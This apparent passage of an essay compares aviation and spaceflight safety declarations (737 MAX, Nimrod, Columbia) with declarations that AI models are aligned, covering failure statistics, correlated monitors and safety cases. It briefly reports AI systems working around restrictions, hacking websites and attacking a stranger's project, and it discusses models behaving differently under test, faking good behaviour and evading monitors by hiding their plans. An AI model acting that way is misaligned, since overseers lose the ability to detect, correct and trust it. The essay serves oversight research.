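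Responsibility is divided in the same way. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, explains that in commercial aviation the manufacturer makes the safety argument for an aircraft's design, the maintenance organisation for its maintenance and the airline for its operation. It adds that this works because commercial flying takes place in a "clearly defined, stable and well-understood context".

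American regulators first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 they approved the 737 MAX as a modified version of it. For a modified aircraft, regulators concentrate on what has changed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

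Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and the software could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. The company later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and then do so again. Boeing assumed that if MCAS switched on by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise a familiar kind of fault and stop it, which was much easier to believe of the first version. After each change the aircraft was still a 737 and the software was still called MCAS, but together the changes had made a mistaken activation far more dangerous.

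Two MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. According to the German broadcaster DW, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor on each plane had falsely indicated to MCAS that the plane was about to stall.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, then examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote its finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved in overseeing it,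 to assess Boeing's plans properly. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as in effect auditing its own design.

Continuing airworthiness might still have caught the mistake, and the FAA acted quickly. According to the summary of the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), the agency issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash. But the directive only added instructions for pilots to the flight manual and left MCAS unchanged. It therefore relied on the same assumption as the design, that pilots would recognise the fault in time, and the second crash came four months later.

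Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it was triggered. Regulators were able to withdraw the original approval, demand changes and approve the aircraft again because they had not treated certification as final.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2002 the British armed forces began to require one for each type of military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969. Engineers finished the Nimrod's safety case in 2005. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, just after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died.

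Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had reached a duct carrying very hot air. Most probably, a tank overflowed during refuelling, and the fuel ran back along the fuselage and in through its joints. If so, the Military Aviation Authority points out, every part worked as its designers intended, as in the Airbus accident at Warsaw. The danger came from three design decisions. Engineers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added a second system fed by it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

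Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a summary of the review. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists errors that anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the zone of the fire would detect a fire and put it out | The zone had no such equipment |
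| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight |

The mismatch in the last row is large. If the figure of one in a million applied to a whole aircraft, the RAF would have needed about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night to average one leak a fortnight, but it had a few dozen at most.

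Three organisations shared the work, and each relied on the others. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that its staff deliberately withheld these figures from their customer. The open hazards included H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. The Ministry of Defence team did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed the work off, and later classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of the reports.

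Haddon-Cave traced this to everyone involved believing that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who think they already know the answer have little reason to search hard for hazards, and they treat the search as paperwork. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that the paperwork took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

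The 30-year record was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the engineers were using it to declare the aircraft safe after it had aged and its use had changed. For about the first 20 years, the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment. From the late 1990s, when the Nimrods were older and leaked more, the RAF flew them harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Military Aviation Authority also mentions three earlier losses, from a collision with birds, a stall, and a fire that the crew could not put out.

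The safety case received hardly any upkeep afterwards. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the safety case existed. The complete version was available on one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but it did not change the safety case's conclusion.

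### Foam that kept falling off

Unlike the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case, NASA's engineers took the hazard seriously at first. The Space Shuttle's orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode into space attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. The tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry were so delicate that light pressure from a thumbnail would mark them. The design rules therefore did not allow the tank to shed debris.

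The space shuttle's external tank shed debris on the first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of the orbiter's tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing that flight if they had known about the debris in advance. But the orbiter, *Columbia*, returned safely, and so did the next flight. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and over the years NASA came to treat foam damage as a maintenance job between flights.

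During a flight in 1988, debris knocked a tile off the orbiter *Atlantis*, exposing its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said the heat might have burned through without the plate.

The largest pieces came from a block of foam called the left bipod ramp, where the tank was joined to the orbiter. In October 2002 a piece about a foot long broke off and damaged one of the booster rockets. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss it knew of from this ramp as an anomaly, which meant the problem had to be resolved or explained before the next launch. This time its managers asked for a study instead, and let the study's deadline slip until after the next two flights. At the review for the first of those flights, the conclusion on one slide was that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no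 added risk)". One reason given was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

The second of those flights was *Columbia*'s last. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, foam from the left bipod ramp struck the front edge of the left wing and broke the heat protection there. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

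Most of the 112 flights had not lost foam from the bipod ramp, so they provided little evidence of how much damage that foam could do. The Board found six earlier losses from that spot, two of which NASA had missed at the time. If each loss had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the orbiter, all six crews would still have come home about 40 per cent of the time, so six safe landings were no reason to think the seventh would be safe.

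NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight. The Board called this calculation a sleight of hand. The calculation left out three known losses and treated flights without usable pictures as flights without foam loss. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent. The smallpox commissions had faced the same problem of missing observations, and refused to count a country as clear until they knew that somebody there would have noticed a case.

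### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already studied why NASA launched the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 with a known fault in a booster joint. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a collection published by NASA, credits her with most of the chapter of the *Columbia* report that compares the two accidents. She calls the pattern the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation meets something that breaks its own rules, survives it, and gradually redefines it as normal.

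According to the chapter, the first time foam hit the orbiter or hot gas wore away a rubber O-ring in a booster joint, engineers recognised that the design was not supposed to allow it. They analysed the damage and concluded that the Shuttle could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent, so when the same thing happened again, engineers no longer treated it as a warning, because their analysis now predicted it. NASA's reassuring label for such problems was "in-family". Somewhat worse damage was then only slightly outside past experience, and once a crew had survived it, it became part of past experience too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this expanding experience to "an elastic waistband".

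Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate *Challenger*, compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board replied that the resemblance was clear only in hindsight. Unlike someone playing Russian roulette, who knows the gun may be loaded, NASA's managers looked at one incident at a time, between flights on which nothing went wrong, and believed they understood the risk.

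Engineers have to learn that some surprises are harmless. The Shuttle was an experimental vehicle with many anomalies on every mission, and NASA could not have flown it if each one had grounded the fleet. But accepting an anomaly is learning, rather than normalization, only if somebody finds out why the damage was tolerable. NASA never tested what would happen if bipod foam hit the front edge of a wing, and knew only that the crews had come back.

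### How a declaration can undo itself

Weick pointed out that success goes unnoticed. A declaration of safety can make this worse by shifting the burden of proof from people who want to fly to people who want to stop. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that NASA had reversed the burden in this way by requiring a contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch".

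On the cold night before the launch, the contractor's engineers were worried but could not prove the danger, because they had no test data on how cold affected the O-rings. They had realised they needed to test this in 1985, after an earlier launch in unusually cold weather. But the problem's official status delayed the tests, even though the results could have changed that status. The tests had low priority because the wear was within past experience, there was a second ring behind the first, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

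Declaring a system safe also affects where money goes. NASA gave time and staff to problems that it had labelled serious. Over the decade before *Columbia*, the Shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and a problem labelled routine had little chance of getting a share of what was left. The Ministry of Defence was trying to cut its logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent in five years while engineers were writing the Nimrod's safety case. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes the financial pressure. An official report had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the Nimrod's safety, but it is easy to cut spending on a fleet that everyone considers safe.

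Another problem is deciding when to reassess safety. NASA had a procedure for redoing its hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but not when the existing design behaved unexpectedly, so it kept the old analysis after the damage of October 2002. The design of the 737 MAX did change, but nobody reassessed all the changes together.

These accidents do not show how often declarations of safety do harm, because investigators wrote about them only after people had died, and sound aircraft approvals do not lead to public inquiries. The budget cuts might also have happened without any declaration. NASA's cuts, which came after *Columbia*'s early years, followed the end of the Cold War, when the space programme lost its main political purpose.

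In 1982, NASA began calling the Shuttle "operational", as if it were an airliner. After *Challenger*, the NASA official Richard Truly said that the word had fooled nobody inside the programme but had given the public the wrong impression. NASA then largely stopped using it, but kept scheduling launches as though the Shuttle were operational. Refusing to call a system safe does little good if everybody still plans as though it is.

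### What declarations are good for

The smallpox campaign would probably have gone worse without a declaration to aim at. If the goal had only been to reduce smallpox, a government with three cases a year would have had little reason to keep searching. Because the goal was no cases for two years, with proof that any case would have been noticed, every country knew what it had to do, and the prospect of ending vaccination made the effort worthwhile.

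Narrow declarations have a good record too. After *Challenger*, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the booster joint before it let the Shuttle fly again. The Shuttle made 110 more flights, and the joint never caused another accident. The statement "we have fixed this joint" stayed true. It became dangerous only if people took it to mean that NASA had also fixed how it handled warnings. The *Columbia* investigators described this mistake at the start of their analysis. After an accident, an organisation repairs the part, replaces or retrains the person, and acquires "the belief that the problem is solved".

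NASA's own reviews also sometimes worked. When engineers found damaged wiring and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a Shuttle, managers stopped launches, in some cases for months. NASA was under the same schedule pressure in these cases, but it acted well on problems it had classified correctly.

Safety cases also have defenders. Even Haddon-Cave, their best-known critic, calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "risk cases", write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". He told the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. According to the Military Aviation Authority, a good safety case lets designers remove hazards while changes are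 still cheap. It also records which use the argument covers, so people can see when a new use falls outside it. Nobody checked the Nimrod's new use against its 30-year record in this way.

British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform, where an explosion and fires killed 167 people in 1988. Leveson has criticised the method, but *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replies that published North Sea data do not support the criticism. It adds that Leveson's paper gives too much space to one well-known failure, the Nimrod. The point about the Nimrod is fair, but operators changed much else after Piper Alpha, so the North Sea data cannot show how much of any improvement came from safety cases.

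Even the Nimrod's safety case usefully listed and numbered the hazard that proved fatal. Haddon-Cave believed that the accident would not have happened if the people responsible had then done the work with proper care. The requirement to declare the aircraft safe had led them to the hazard, but they didn't examine it properly because they were already confident that the aircraft was safe.

NASA responded better to a broken safety declaration in 2005, when the Shuttle first flew again after *Columbia*. It had redesigned the part of the fuel tank that shed the fatal piece of foam, but according to BTW Media, the tank then lost a large piece from a different area. The crew landed safely, as crews had after many earlier foam losses, but this time NASA stopped flying and redesigned the tank again. AI developers who declare a model aligned will need to be just as willing to reopen the question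 after a harmless surprise.

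## What could a developer justifiably declare, and on what evidence?

A developer who wants to declare a model aligned will probably cite the model's record first. NASA and the owners of the Nimrod read too much into their records, but a record without failures is still some evidence, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much.

Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of failing on each use, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

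If a model completes a million test trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails no more than about three times per million uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once a day, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure.

In 1993 the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how likely a system that has worked so far is to go on working, which is closer to what a customer wants to know. In a simple version of their argument, somebody who knows almost nothing about the system treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of 2*n* such trials is 1/(2*n* + 1). If the first *n* trials succeed, the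 chance that the next *n* will too is therefore (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), only slightly more than a half. By the same reasoning, a million trials without a failure justify 99 per cent confidence only that the next 10,000 will also succeed.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. If one real use in 1,000 is of a kind that no tester tried, every one of those uses could fail, and the trials would not have revealed it. At a billion uses a day, that would be a million failures a day.

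Statistical bounds such as the rule of three also assume that the trials are independent. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's 100 simulated scenarios. The institute could run each scenario a thousand times, but if the model tends to behave the same way whenever it meets the same scenario, the 100,000 runs would be closer to 100 independent trials. For 100 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the rate of such attempts.

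The bound of 3/*n* also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only a share *c* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*cn*). After a million apparently clean trials, reviewers who catch one failure in ten can rule out only failure rates above 30 per million. Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August 2026 assessment. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI led it to go back through its old runs.

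Running more trials doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. One remedy is to collect some of the evidence from real use, starting small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had been through the usual tests, but staff soon saw it work around restrictions in ways the tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

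### When ten layers protect no better than one

Developers usually back up a model's good behaviour with monitors, filters and limits on what the model can reach, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are weaknesses and an accident happens only when they line up.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from layered safeguards depends on whether the layers fail in the same situations. If ten layers each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same situations, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Even a small overlap greatly increases the risk. If a single kind of situation defeats every layer and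 comes up once in 100 uses, the overall failure rate is at least 1 per cent, which is a hundred million times the rate for independent failures.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheaper methods share nearly all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they like; in the second, another AI model does the rating; and in the third, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. All three may fail if the model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Other pairs of methods share fewer weaknesses. Two AI systems that argue opposite sides before a human judge might expose each other's deceptions, unless they collude. Collusion isn't a risk when researchers adjust a model's internal activity directly, but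 a model that learned to deceive early might fool them.

This comparison is a matter of judgement, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, and it covers only training methods. Developers could instead measure how often their monitors miss the same attacks. Suppose an engineer stages 1,000 attacks, and each of two monitors misses 100. If the monitors fail independently, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 80 get past both, the second monitor catches only 20 of the 100 that the first misses. This could easily happen if both monitors read the model's written reasoning and the model has stopped writing down its plans.

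### Reasons to trust a record

The Littlewood and Strigini result applies to somebody who starts out knowing almost nothing about the system. Knowing how it works can make the same record far more convincing.

Suppose two developers have each run a million trials without a failure. Each thinks its model either lacks a certain fault or has it and fails, on average, once in a million uses. The first developer has limited the model's permissions in a way that ought to prevent the failure, and before the trials was 90 per cent sure that the fault was absent. The second had no such reason and was 10 per cent sure. A faulty model would get through a million trials without failing about 37 per cent of the time. By Bayes's rule, the first developer should now be about 96 per cent sure that the fault is absent, and the second about 23 per cent sure. The probability that another million trials will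 also be clean is about 98 per cent for the first developer and 51 per cent for the second.

The first developer's extra confidence is justified only if the reason for it is sound. But a developer who knows the mechanism also knows which changes would matter. If somebody widens the model's permissions, the developer knows at once that the old record no longer supports the same conclusion.

Adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to make a system fail, can find failures that random trials would probably miss. If one request in a billion triggers a failure, a million random requests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, whereas an attacker who guesses what kind of request to try may find it in an afternoon. If attackers find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because they don't sample at random and may be bad at searching. Developers can test the attackers' skill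 by planting known faults. If the attackers find 18 out of 20 and nothing else, that is fairly reassuring about similar faults.

Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. These are good results for the failures OpenAI already knew about, but they are weaker evidence about future failures, because the company built the safeguards with the known ones in mind.

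### Safety cases for a system that keeps changing

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

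The proposal would make developers start the argument during training, well before a product exists. The Mythos 5 incident shows why this is sensible, because that model reached a stranger's project during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different safeguards for each stage of development and use. Researchers first keep the model in a closed environment, then staff use it under close monitoring, and finally the public gets it with further protection against misuse. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A safety case for the closed environment provides little evidence about public use, so each move needs a new argument, much as an aircraft needs new inspections to remain airworthy.

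The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and outside reviewers can look for what they missed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced that four organisations would send staff to work inside the company. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

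Apollo will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

This set is good because the claims rest on different sources of evidence and depend on one another in clear ways. If the fourth claim is false, the second and third lose much of their support, since a model could have planned subversion without anyone seeing it, but the first would still provide some reassurance.

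The fourth organisation, Transluce, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment. It can read the safety case documents and the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results about internal models, and OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. But Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get, and the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

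In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors who see only what they ask for can check the claims in a safety case, but they are less likely to discover a problem that nobody thought to include.

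### A rating that went up

Anthropic has already done this several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. That is a sensible way to handle a series of similar models, as long as somebody checks whether each new one falls within the scope.

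Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims and attaches a degree of confidence to most of them. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without the company's monitoring detecting it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if this one did. The claims are therefore much like correlated layers and do not provide eight separate reasons for confidence.

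Anthropic thought the claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. Under that definition, calling a model aligned without qualification would mean vouching for every computation it might perform in every context. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low.

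Even so, the report was soon out of date. It covers the period up to 15 July 2026, and about ten days later Mythos 5, one of the models it assesses, began its attack on the stranger's software project.

METR has reviewed these reports under varying conditions. In March, METR (2026) promised to update its review of an earlier report if Anthropic's public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. This keeps a review of one document from appearing to endorse another. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can suppress bad reviews, the good ones that appear are weaker evidence, even if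 it has never used that power. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. METR had much deeper access for its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss under Anthropic's redactions, so readers can see where the gaps are.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Rating a risk "low" doesn't settle whether anybody should accept it. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values and change them. They conclude that developers should ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can make sure that they don't fall far or land on anything hard.

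Their test sets three conditions for accepting the remaining risk. First, the risk must be limited, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people are exposed. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, but a low probability is not enough to make a catastrophic risk acceptable. Second, the risk must be justified to the people who bear it, and acceptance of the technology by a company or even a majority is not sufficient. Third, the judgement must be modifiable, because circumstances change. For example, playground equipment that was safe for decades has begun to burn children as summers get hotter.

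The second condition adds the most to the safety cases and risk reports, which are mostly about how much risk there is. UK AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its hacking exercise, but part of that risk fell on a software maintainer who did not know about the exercise and could not object.

Van Lier and colleagues wrote the test for robots that keep learning and left systems based on language models to later work. The conditions carry over fairly well to these systems, but they are harder to meet. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if it later changes its mind about the risk. If nobody would survive a failure, a promise to revise the judgement afterwards is worthless, so the judgement depends entirely on limiting the risk in advance. The test also doesn't specify how small the risk has to be. The EU's AI Act has the same gap, since it requires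 providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable without fully defining "acceptable".

### A specimen declaration

The following declaration is for an invented product, an assistant called Ledger 3 that pays and chases invoices for small firms.

| Part | What the developer declares |
|---|---|
| Model | Ledger 3, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with version 12 of its instructions and tools for reading invoices, requesting payments and messaging the customer |
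| Target | What the customer intends, as set out in the customer's written instructions |
| Settled property | The assistant cannot pay anyone outside the customer's approved list. The developer has proved this for the software that carries out payments |
| Measured property | The assistant hides a failed task from the customer less than once in 10,000 tasks, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Uses | Invoices in English, for firms with up to 50 staff and payments up to £1,000. Payroll, tax and work with other AI agents are excluded |
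| Assumptions | Nobody retrains the model, no session lasts more than two hours, the customer keeps the approved list accurate, and the bank's software works as documented |
| Monitoring | A named team reads 2,000 randomly chosen tasks a week. An outside assessor secretly plants hidden failures among them, measures how many the team catches, and can publish the results |
| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as anyone changes the weights, instructions or tools |
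| Withdrawal | After any payment to someone off the list, or three real hidden failures in four weeks. The head of monitoring can withdraw the declaration alone, and every payment then waits for the customer's approval |

The figure of one in 10,000 comes from a trial release. Reviewers read 50,000 tasks, chosen at random from the real work of customers who had agreed to this, and found no hidden failures except some that the assessor had planted. They caught 80 of the 100 planted failures, so the upper bound on the rate of hidden failures is 3/(0.8 × 50,000), or about one in 13,000. The developer rounds this up to one in 10,000 because the 80 per cent is an estimate. Using real work greatly reduces the risk that the model was behaving well for a test, but firms that volunteer for a trial may still differ from those that buy the product later.

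The developer chose three failures in four weeks because that threshold seldom raises a false alarm but usually catches a tenfold rise in the rate of hidden failures within a month. The team reads 8,000 tasks in four weeks. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and the team still catches 80 per cent of hidden failures, it should find 0.64 on average, and it will find three or more less than 3 per cent of the time. If the rate rises to one in 1,000, it should find 6.4 on average, and it will find three or more about 95 per cent of the time.

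A developer could fill in the same rows for a general assistant, but some entries would be much weaker. The list of uses would be enormous, and nobody could run enough trials to estimate usefully how often the model would take catastrophic actions. For those actions, the developer would need an argument like Anthropic's, that the model probably lacks the ability to carry them out unnoticed. The declaration would also need an early expiry date, since a new version of the model might invalidate that argument within months.

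### Too weak to use, or too easy to file away?

The Ledger 3 declaration tells a customer enough to decide whether to use the assistant. A firm with 1,000 tasks a month should expect at most about one hidden failure every ten months, involving no more than £1,000, and can weigh that against the time saved. The declaration doesn't establish that alignment is solved, or even that the assistant has good values.

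A government that has to decide whether to let a company train a far more capable system will get much less help. No one can yet fill in the rows that matter most for such a system, and a bolder declaration without the evidence would only hide this. The empty rows give the government a reason to delay or to demand stronger limits.

The other complaint is that declarations become paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did. AI companies are under pressure to let this happen. If a model technically crosses a company's risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it, and argues that changing it should require a much stronger reason. A developer could likewise rewrite the conditions for withdrawing a declaration once they were met.

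Some evidence suggests that these documents can affect what companies do or admit. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, and METR publicly disputed whether the company had already crossed a warning threshold. OpenAI suspended a model that it wanted to use. None of these decisions took a profitable product off the market, so they are only a mild test of the documents' influence.

Developers can make the paperwork problem less likely by giving the power to withdraw a declaration to someone who is not responsible for sales, and by having outsiders approve any change to its conditions. The planted failures also help, because a team that has stopped reading the tasks will stop finding the failures. The developer of Ledger 3 could also rehearse a withdrawal twice a year, without warning the staff, to check whether the payments stop.
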